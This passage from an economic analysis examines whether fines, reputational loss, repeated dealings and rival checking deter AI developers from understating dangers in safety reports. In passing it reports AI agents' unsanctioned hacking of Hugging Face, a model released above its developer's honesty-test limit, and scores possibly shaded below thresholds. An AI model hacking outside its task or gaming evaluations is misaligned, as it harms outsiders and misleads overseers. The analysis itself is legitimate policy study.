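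California is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. It named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the penalty for each violation could double if a court found both liable. The state also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If those orders slowed OpenAI's research, they could cost it more than the penalties.

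OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In these remarks, he did not address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were accurate. Courts may find them accurate, or too vague to mislead anyone.

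The two sides also disagree about the investigation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If that is true, even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get the records that would show what a company knew. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

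California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so discounting would hardly reduce a penalty imposed soon after the suit. But a trial and appeals could take years. The case also began with a victim that noticed the attack, whereas readers of a slanted system card seldom notice the slant.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but they cannot collect civil penalties. In November four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking only for court orders. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings about their technology, including a statement in Anthropic's share registration that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that describes its risks frankly may worry that doing so will help someone sue it later.

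### Commitments without a legal penalty

Most of AI developers' safety promises began as voluntary commitments. Research on other industries gives little reason to expect companies to keep such promises reliably. In the Responsible Care programme, American chemical companies pledged to improve their environmental performance, but for years the trade association neither checked compliance nor expelled members that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members improved more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in a 2013 study of chemical plants, estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Companies may have joined to improve their reputation without changing how their factories operated.

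Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through, but those that had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to. Regulators might therefore get more compliance from regular inspections than from threatening companies into making promises.

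Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could judge only what the companies had made public, so a company with a low score may have been keeping a promise without saying so. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises.

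*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects cases in which developers bent or changed their own rules. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, which campaigns on the issue, and she looked for failures without counting the promises that companies kept. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

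A single score just under a limit does not prove misreporting, since an honest developer could have improved the model until it passed. But a developer that wanted to avoid the consequences of exceeding the limit would also aim for such a score. If outsiders could see many results, an unusual number just below the limits would be evidence that some developers were shading their scores, even if no single case could be proved. There are too few frontier models for this yet.

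Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, and the updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but Google has not confirmed this.

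The original version of Anthropic's framework required the company to pause if a model crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, has said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. In Becker's model, a stricter promise raises G, because an honest score above the threshold costs the developer more. Unless the chance or size of a penalty also rises, the strictest frameworks will create the strongest temptation to misreport.

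Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, saying in effect that it could not keep such a promise alone while competitors continued. Just before SB 53 took effect, it had published a separate document to comply with the law, which sets out risk tiers but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also keeps its compliance document separate from its main framework. A developer that faces a penalty for breaking its own rules has a reason to weaken them, and SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

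## Reputational loss as a penalty

A developer that publishes a misleading report risks reputational loss as well as a fine. Reputational loss, R, is what a company loses when customers, investors, staff and partners learn what it did and deal with it less, or on worse terms. Customers may cancel contracts or demand discounts, lenders may charge more interest, and engineers may want higher pay to stay. This penalty costs the state nothing, has no statutory cap, and does not require anyone to win a court case first.

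### How economists measure it

Companies don't publish a figure for lost reputation, so economists infer it from share prices. In an event study, they compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. If the shares fall by 12% when the expected fall was 2%, the abnormal return is −10%. For a company worth $5 billion, that is a loss of $500 million.

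Some of this loss has nothing to do with reputation. Investors expect fines and lawsuits and mark the shares down for them. If the company had falsified its accounts, its shares were also too expensive to begin with, and they would fall to their proper level even if every customer and lender forgave it. Economists subtract both amounts and treat the rest as lost reputation:

R = total abnormal loss − fines and settlements − correction of the false price

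Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, give the example of a company with $100 of assets on its books and a market value of 1.5 times that, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, the market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, a $15 fall corrects the overstatement, and any further fall reflects legal penalties or lost reputation.

Because R is a remainder, it includes every error in the other terms and the effect of any unrelated bad news from the same days. It also includes costs that few people would call reputational, such as the time managers spend on the investigation.

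### Companies that falsified their accounts

Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 enforcement actions for false accounts that the SEC and the US Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002, and followed them until November 2005. For 384 of the companies, they had enough data to divide the loss in market value into its components. They added together each company's abnormal returns on the days when news of its case emerged, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value.

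| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements with shareholders | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of the false price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Reputational loss | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The paper puts the reputational loss at "over 7.5 times" the legal penalties, but its dollar totals give a ratio of 7.46. The small difference arises because the paper lists the settlements as 5.53% of the loss, when its own figures make them 5.63%. 7.5 is still a fair round number. On these proportions, the company that inflated its value by $15 would lose that $15, about $5 more in legal penalties and about $41 in reputation.

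The ratio describes the total, not the typical company. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and two settlements, by Cendant and AOL Time Warner, account for about 60% of the money shareholders recovered. For 78 of the 384 companies, the calculation showed no reputational loss.

The sample also contains only companies that the authorities pursued. Many cases began with a dramatic announcement, and the shares fell by an average of 25% in a day. If the SEC tends to pursue cases that cause an uproar, the study will overstate the loss when misreporting comes to light quietly. Other choices in the study probably understate the loss. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, so the economists could not count their later losses. Among the 194 that survived, the reputational loss was about nine times the legal penalties. The result is also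 fairly insensitive to the correction. When the economists used a ratio 50% higher to convert book values into market values, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties.

Later doubts concern the databases used in much research on financial misconduct. Karpoff (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, summarises work in which he and three co-authors compared four databases of restatements, lawsuits and SEC releases with detailed histories of 1,243 cases. More than 150 papers had used these databases. Depending on the database, between 2.6% and 42.6% of the events involved fraud, and the first entry for a case came on average 109 to 1,008 days after the news had become public. When they repeated a test with a different database, they got the same result only 39% of the time.

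The 2008 study avoids the worst of these problems because its three authors compiled their cases from enforcement records and traced 371 of them back to the event that first drew the SEC's attention. However, all three also worked on the comparison of databases and used much the same kind of case history as the benchmark. Their criticism of the databases therefore doesn't independently confirm their earlier figures.

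Companies that spent money on research, or whose assets were largely intangible, tended to lose a larger share to reputational damage, although both estimates narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The economists think this is because such companies depend on promises that nobody can fully write into a contract. An AI developer that sells access to a model it keeps changing also depends on such promises.

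### When the victims are outsiders

False accounts harm a company's own investors, who rely on them when buying shares, while pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that share prices fall when news of a violation breaks, but only by roughly as much as the legal penalties would explain.

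*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, as summarized by the asset manager Mirova, examined 478 violations reported in newspapers between 1980 and 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% on the first report of an allegation and by 1.58% on formal charges. Where data on penalties were available, the penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, more than the average share loss of 0.62%. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, the economists attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

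Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They then applied the method to more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

British enforcement cases provided a cleaner test than American ones. An American case produces about ten public events on average, often over several years, so the sum of the share price movements may include the effects of leaks and unrelated news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) raise this objection to the 2008 accounting study in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. In Britain, one announcement contained nearly all the news. The Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it was over, and gave the fine and any compensation in the same statement. Shareholders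 almost never sued afterwards.

The economists started with 341 statements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 about listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear or other news about the company came out at the same time, which left 40. In 26 of these, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering. The abnormal return covers three days, starting the day before the announcement.

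| Average, as a share of market value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to outsiders (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Abnormal return beyond fines and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Only the losses in the first group were statistically significant. They were about 7.5 times the fines and compensation, nearly the same ratio as in the American study, though with 26 cases the match may be a coincidence. Armour and colleagues' headline figure, that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines, covers all 40 cases and leaves out compensation, which would lower the ratio to about five.

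Fourteen cases are too few to prove that harming outsiders costs a company nothing, since the published statistics are consistent with an average abnormal return anywhere from about −2% to +2.6%. But the two groups differed significantly, and the pollution studies point the same way. A column on the economics website VoxEU about the British study concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders.

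### Who would punish a misleading danger report

When a developer understates a danger, the people at risk are mostly outsiders. If it understates its model's biology scores and a terrorist then uses the model, most of the victims will never have been its customers. Half of the 14 British cases of harm to outsiders were failures to report transactions as the rules required, an offense fairly similar to giving the public a misleading safety report. But a misleading system card also deceives people who deal with the developer, and some of them could penalize it.

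Customers may have the least reason to punish a developer for understating a danger, because they get a better product earlier and run into fewer refusals. A bank that uses the model to write software is unlikely to cancel its contract because the developer reported too low a virology score. It would care much more if the developer had hidden a tendency to delete files or leak confidential data. Customers who care can often switch quickly, since several developers sell similar services over the internet. But if they conclude that every developer understates dangers, switching gains them nothing, and the reputational damage spreads to the whole industry.

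Volkswagen's experience suggests that even deceived customers may keep buying. The group sold a record 10.3 million vehicles worldwide in 2016, the year after it admitted the deception.

Investors also profit from the misreporting as long as it stays hidden. They lose money when the company is fined or sued, and they may suspect that managers who distort safety results also distort the accounts. That suspicion is the most likely cause of losses as large as those in the 2008 study. Investors in a private company can't easily sell their shares, but they can refuse to invest more, and frontier developers need a great deal of investment.

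Staff are the most likely to notice misreporting, because some of them ran the tests. Rivals are also eager to hire them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. For a developer, losing a few leading researchers could be worse than losing many customers. But employees who own shares lose money if a scandal breaks, and may prefer to say nothing.

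A government is a customer and also represents the outsiders. Officials who relied on a false cyber score to decide where to deploy a model would have been deceived directly, and they could exclude the developer from future contracts. But they might find it hard to replace a model that their agencies use in classified work.

When an insurer covers a developer's liability, harm to outsiders can also become a loss for one of the developer's business partners. The insurer pays the victims' claims, so it has reason to read system cards closely and to raise the developer's premium after a misleading one. Few insurers seem ready for this role. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

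A reputation for danger can also attract customers. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and received far more attention than a routine release would have brought. It released the full model that November. If outsiders showed that a model was much better at breaking into computers than its system card said, companies that want to test their own defences would learn that the product is more useful than they thought. Correcting false financial accounts lowers a company's value, but this correction could raise it. An event study would then show little loss even if many people had stopped trusting the developer.

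This objection is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, where the dangerous capability has few legitimate buyers and could lead lawmakers to impose new restrictions. It also applies better to a developer that announces a danger than to one that hides it, because a developer that is caught gets publicity for its model's power, but everyone also learns that its reports are unreliable. And if a danger reliably brought in more money than the safeguards cost, the developer would have had no reason to understate it.

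### What followed disputes over AI results

The best-known disputes so far have been about exaggerated abilities. Exaggeration misleads customers directly, so any reputational loss should be easier to find than when a developer understates a danger.

In April 2025, a conversational version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had submitted to LM Arena ranked second on the leaderboard. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was specially tuned. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking and changed its rules. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions.

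Meta's shares trade publicly, so an event study is possible in principle, but the market moved too much around the release of Llama 4 for one to reliably detect an effect of one or two per cent. The model came out on a Saturday, three days after the US government announced sweeping tariffs. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about a tenth of its value on the Thursday and Friday before the release and rose by 9.5% on the following Wednesday. Meta's business also hardly depended on the model, since nearly all its revenue comes from advertising and developers could download Llama free of charge. Its revenue in the second quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

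The affair may have done Meta more damage internally. In June 2025 the company agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive to run a new AI division. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4. But many developers had also found the model disappointing, so the effect of the leaderboard dispute can't be isolated.

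OpenAI's dispute concerned its o3 model, which the company said in December 2024 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version and got about 10%. Epoch said OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and OpenAI's original chart had included a lower figure close to Epoch's. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

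OpenAI's annualised revenue nearly doubled over the same period, from about $5.5 billion in December 2024 to about $10 billion in June 2025. Customers didn't leave in large numbers. But few of them were paying for research mathematics, and demand for chatbots was growing so fast that it would have hidden a modest loss.

Investors can react sharply when an AI product looks weak. On 8 February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after reporters noticed a factual error in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. The error may explain only part of the fall, because Microsoft had presented a rival product the day before.

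There is less evidence on safety disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed its missing filters, so neither had a daily share price to study. Revenue figures are a poor substitute. OpenAI's reported annual revenue rate rose from just over $20 billion for 2025 to an unconfirmed figure of about $70 billion in September 2026, roughly two months after the disclosure. If the second figure is right, the attack did not stop OpenAI from growing very quickly.

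The incident may still have cost OpenAI money. The two figures use different measures, and much of the growth may have come before July. Businesses often commit to contracts months ahead. OpenAI had also released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, so its sales might have risen even faster without the incident. Some buyers may have taken the attack as proof of what the agents could do. Comparing OpenAI's growth with a rival's would remove some of these problems, but Anthropic, the obvious comparison, found a similar failure of its own soon afterwards. Customers who forgive a loss of control might still leave a developer that had falsified its test results.

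### What reputation adds to the expected penalty

In the running example, the developer gains $200 million by misreporting and has a 2% chance of punishment. Suppose the legal penalty is $2.1 billion, the EU's maximum for a company with $70 billion in turnover. If customers, investors and staff react as strongly as they did to false accounts, R is 7.5 times the legal penalty, or $15.75 billion. The expected penalty is then

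0.02 × ($2.1 billion + $15.75 billion) = $357 million

and the developer reports honestly. If they react as they did to pollution, R is zero, the expected penalty is $42 million, and the developer misreports. The two are equal to the gain at an R of $7.9 billion, about 3.8 times the legal penalty.

The ratio of 7.5 is borrowed for illustration, since nobody has measured one for an AI developer. Armour and colleagues found that the size of the payment did not predict the size of the reputational loss, so R may also have no fixed relation to the fine. A legislature that raised the fine by $1 million would add $170,000 to the expected penalty if R were always 7.5 times the fine, but only $20,000 if R did not depend on the fine.

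Scaling the loss to the company's value instead gives a similar result for a very large developer. If a developer worth $500 billion lost 2.31% of its value, the average British loss for harm to customers or investors, it would lose about $11.6 billion. With the same $2.1 billion fine, the expected penalty would be about $273 million, still enough to deter. A developer worth $100 billion would have a reputational loss of only $2.3 billion, and the expected penalty would be about $88 million.

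Reputational loss can also come earlier than a fine, and more often. Only 2% of misleading reports end in a legal penalty, but outsiders notice 10%. If customers and investors react as soon as outsiders publish their evidence, R applies with a probability of 10%, and a loss of about $1.6 billion is enough to deter. In the American accounting cases, the 25% fall on the first bad news usually came before any charges. But just over half of those first announcements were the companies' own admissions of irregularities. An accused AI developer would be more likely to dispute the evidence, which would weaken the reaction. An honest developer facing a mistaken accusation could also suffer the same loss.

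Even a large reputational loss does little to deter misreporting when detection is extremely rare. For claims about internal testing, the chance of punishment was 0.2%, so a reputational loss (R) of $15.75 billion gives an expected penalty of about $36 million. If the whole loss followed as soon as outsiders noticed a misleading claim, which they do about 1% of the time, the expected penalty would rise to about $162 million, and the developer would still gain by misreporting.

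## Repeated dealings among a few developers

Most of a reputational loss is future profit that a company will no longer earn. Economists have worked out when that profit is large enough to keep a company honest, and much depends on how long the company expects its dealings to last. Some AI developers believe that a race among them will soon be over.

### Why honesty can pay

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market in which no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot judge quality before they pay, but they tell one another about bad purchases, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. Firms still cheat for the one-time gain if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because they would earn nothing on future sales by staying honest.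 Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality.

A firm keeps its word only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the gain. This requires a price far enough above its recoverable costs. Klein and Leffler compare the premium buyers pay to "protection money".

In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an early version of his 1983 article, Shapiro (1980) calculated the smallest premium that stops a firm from exploiting its reputation by cheating on quality. This premium equals the cost the firm would save by cheating, multiplied by the interest rate. If buyers notice cheating only some of the time, Shapiro divides the interest rate by the chance that they notice, which makes the premium larger.

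The same reasoning gives a condition for AI developers. Let V be the value of trust, meaning the extra profit that a developer earns each year because others believe its reports. A government might buy its models without repeating every test, for instance. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's profit counts today. At a discount factor of 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 now, and $100 the year after is worth $81. A developer that loses its trust for ever, starting next year, loses

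V × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = V × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

in today's money, or nine times V when δ is 0.9. If p is the chance that a misleading report costs the developer its trust, it will report honestly when

G ≤ p × V × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

In the running example, G is $200 million and p is 2%, so trust must be worth about $1.1 billion a year. The present value of that over all future years is $10 billion, the same as the penalty in Becker's model. Shapiro's formula gives the same annual figure. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11.1%, and $200 million × 0.111 ÷ 0.02 is about $1.1 billion.

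The reputational loss, R, is what investors think the years of lost trust are worth, so adding the lost trust to R would count the same loss twice. The new formula shows what R depends on. For a developer with $70 billion in revenue, trust would have to bring in extra profit equal to about 1.6% of revenue, which is conceivable, but for one with $1 billion it would have to bring in more than 100% of revenue.

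Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. If the value of trust grows by 5% a year, the developer in the example needs that value to be only about $610 million next year. Price wars weaken the incentive to be honest, because a developer that sells access at cost to win customers earns no premium for honesty, and only the hope of later profits can restrain it.

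Klein and Leffler also describe how a firm can offer a kind of collateral by spending money on things that lose their value if buyers leave, such as brand advertising. Buyers can see that the firm then has more to lose. Developers spend enormous sums on data centres, but these make poor collateral because other companies would rent the chips if the developer's customers left.

Klein and Leffler's theory fits AI models less well in one respect, because its buyers find out about poor quality by using the product. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as something buyers cannot assess directly even after adopting it, so buyers rely on published scores. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters will never learn from experience whether the model's virology score was reported honestly.

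### When the developer expects the dealings to end

Trust is worth less to a developer that expects to need it for only a short time. Suppose the developer believes that within two years one company will build AI so capable that nobody can catch up. If the developer wins, it will no longer need customers' trust, and if it loses, that trust won't save it. Only two years of trust count, and they are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times V, so V must be about $5.85 billion a year.

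| How long the developer expects trust to matter | Value today of $1 a year | Trust needed per year if p is 2% | Trust needed per year if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | $9.00 | $1.1 billion | $220 million |
| Ten years | $5.86 | $1.7 billion | $340 million |
| Five years | $3.69 | $2.7 billion | $540 million |
| Two years | $1.71 | $5.85 billion | $1.2 billion |
| One year | $0.90 | $11.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
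| Until the race ends, with a 30% chance each year | $1.70 | $5.9 billion | $1.2 billion |

The last column applies if customers and partners withdraw as soon as outsiders notice the problem, without waiting for a legal penalty. For claims about internal testing, p is only 0.2%, so trust would have to be worth about $11 billion a year to deter misreporting, even if it mattered forever.

A developer that believes the race will be decisive probably also expects to gain more from misreporting, because an earlier release might settle who wins. If G doubles to $400 million, the trust needed over two years doubles to $11.7 billion a year.

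The two-year figure may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that others trust the developer until the end. Klein and Leffler explain why this trust would fail if everyone knew the end date. In the last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats however high the premium, and buyers expect this. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so nobody ever trusts the firm.

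The argument fails if nobody knows the end date. Buyers who know only that a firm will disappear one day may still gain by paying for quality, though they will sometimes buy from a firm in its last period. As the bottom row shows, a 30% chance each year that the race will end weakens the incentive about as much as a certain end in two years. But some incentive remains every year, because the developer can never be sure that year is the last. A developer that expects a decisive race but doesn't know when it will end therefore still has some reason to be honest, though much less than one that expects to be selling software in 2040.

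### When the signs are noisy

The argument so far assumes that a developer loses trust only when its reports are misleading. In practice, others see a disputed score or an unexplained gap between two tests, either of which can have an innocent cause. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in a cartel whose members promise to limit their output. Members cannot see how much the others produce, only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak.

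1. The members agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all stop cooperating for a fixed period, and everyone's profits fall.
2. A member that secretly produces more earns more now, but makes it likelier that the price will fall below the trigger.
3. The members set the trigger and the length of the punishment so that this risk outweighs the gain, and nobody cheats.
4. Demand is sometimes weak anyway, so the price sometimes drops below the trigger. Every member can work out that nobody cheated.
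5. They must stop cooperating all the same. If they forgave a low price whenever they believed in one another's innocence, cheating would carry no risk, and the members would start to cheat.

In one of Green and Porter's illustrations, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year, although no firm ever breaks the agreement. They write that these numbers are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

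Developers could face the same problem if they cooperated, for example by warning one another of security flaws and accepting one another's test results. Suppose that a rival's retest looks suspicious after 10% of misleading reports and 4% of honest ones, and that a suspicious result leads the others to stop cooperating for a while. Misreporting raises the chance of a suspension by only six percentage points, so to outweigh a $200 million gain from misreporting, the suspension has to cost the developer $200 million ÷ 0.06, or about $3.3 billion. An honest developer then expects to lose about $133 million per report. If retests of honest reports never looked suspicious, a $2 billion suspension would be enough, and honest developers would lose nothing to suspensions.

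Developers have an advantage over the members of this cartel because a system card carries its publisher's name. Green and Porter assume that the firms cannot single out a suspect, so all of them suffer. Developers could instead suspend one company and go on cooperating among themselves, though that company might still be innocent.

### Why a good name fades

A company with a long honest record can also be tempted to misreport. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a company cannot permanently maintain a reputation for behaviour that goes against its immediate interest when others see only noisy signs of what it does.

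In their model, observers do not know whether a company is honest on principle or an ordinary one that is honest only when it pays. As the company's good record grows, observers become nearly certain that it is principled, and one more bad sign hardly changes their minds. An ordinary company then cheats a little, because doing so barely hurts its reputation. But the small lapses add up, and observers almost surely learn eventually what kind of company it is. If they could see every action exactly, a single lapse would reveal that the company is ordinary, and that threat could keep it honest permanently.

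In the retest example, suspicious results follow 10% of misleading reports and 4% of honest ones. An observer who was 99% sure that a developer always reports honestly would still be about 97.5% sure after one suspicious result. An observer who was only 50% sure would drop to 29%, so a lapse does the least damage to the developer with the best reputation.

For policy, how quickly the truth comes out matters more than whether it eventually does, and the theorem doesn't show how long that will take. With these figures, a developer that misled in every report would publish roughly 140 reports, or 14 years' worth at ten a year, before the observer who started out 99% sure of its honesty thought it equally likely to be dishonest. Better tests would shorten that time.

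Cripps and colleagues accept that a patient company can profit from its good name for a long time, but they suggest that a lasting reputation needs some source of fresh doubt about what kind of company observers are dealing with. A change of management could create that doubt, because observers who have to judge new managers will pay attention to small signs again.

### Rivals as checkers

A rival developer can get clearer evidence of misreporting than almost anyone else. It employs people who design model evaluations, has the computing power to run them, and can win customers by showing that a competitor's claim is false. In the United States, it could also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act if a court counted a system card as advertising.

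In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

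Each company thus published unflattering results about the other, which shows that rivals can do this work. But they mainly tested how the models behave and did not set out to check the dangerous capability scores in each other's system cards. The tests also covered only released models, the ones outsiders can already check the most. Both companies had agreed to the exercise in advance, and a company that expects to fail can decline.

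Any such arrangement is vulnerable because a developer can withdraw access. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but nothing obliged it to. Customers may also discount a competitor's accusation, even when the evidence is good.

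Developers may choose not to expose a rival's misreporting because they fear retaliation. Suppose developer A could win $500 million of business by exposing a misleading report from developer B. B would respond by scrutinising A's reports, which are not perfect either, costing A $100 million a year from next year on. If A expects to deal with B indefinitely, the retaliation costs $900 million in today's money, so A keeps quiet. If A's reports were clean, it would have little to fear from retaliation and would expose B.

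Developers who believe the race will soon be decided are readier to mislead, but they are also readier to expose one another because they have less to lose from retaliation. If only two more years matter, retaliation costs A just $171 million, and A profits from exposing B. Rivals can expose only claims they can check, so this protection is weakest for claims about internal testing.

According to the European Commission, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The case shows that a few expert rivals can cooperate against the public interest and keep it secret for years, and that rewarding the first to confess can lead one of them to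 reveal it, although this agreement did not concern false test results.

### A reputation that developers share

An accusation can also hurt the accuser if the public does not distinguish between developers. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the loss from poor quality falls on the whole industry, so each firm has too little reason to keep its own quality high. Suppose the exposure of a misleading report costs the AI industry $1.1 billion a year in lost trust, spread evenly over five developers. The developer that misreported then loses about $220 million a year. With p at 2%, its expected loss is about $40 million in present value, a fifth of what it gains.

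Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) starts from the fact that people often know little about an individual's record and so judge by the group's. In a 1993 working paper, Tirole applies the idea to corruption. A temporary increase in the gains from corruption tempts many people to cheat at once. This damages their records, which gives them less reason to be honest later. Newcomers with clean records are also suspected, because others cannot tell them apart from the offenders. For some time honesty earns them nothing, so they cheat too, and the suspicion continues after the original offenders are gone. In this model a short crackdown does not restore trust, because convincing people takes a minimum number of honest years. Tirole presents this as an example and does not claim that it holds generally.

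The model fits a small new developer better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are too well known for it to describe closely. If buyers assume after a scandal that every developer understates dangers, a newcomer gains little by paying for thorough tests and publishing a high score.

The Volkswagen scandal also hurt other German carmakers. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used non-German manufacturers as a comparison and estimated that the scandal cut the other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6% and reduced the average value buyers placed on their cars by $2,057. An earlier version of the paper put the American losses of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, and attributed most of this to reputation. Buyers' move away from diesel added to the losses, while some buyers who left Volkswagen for another German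 carmaker partly offset them.

Some of that suspicion was reasonable. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesel vehicles also contained undisclosed emissions software. BMW is a better example of an innocent bystander, since its car generally met the limit in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen.

If a similar loss threatened AI developers, they would have a strong reason to police one another, but also a reason to do it privately. A developer that finds a rival's misleading score could protect the industry's reputation by persuading the rival to correct its next report and say nothing about the last one. Such private pressure can improve behaviour but leave the public misinformed.

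### Two industries that policed themselves

American nuclear operators shared a reputation to an extreme degree, and the law made them share the cost of a large accident at any plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they concluded that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and Congress against all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

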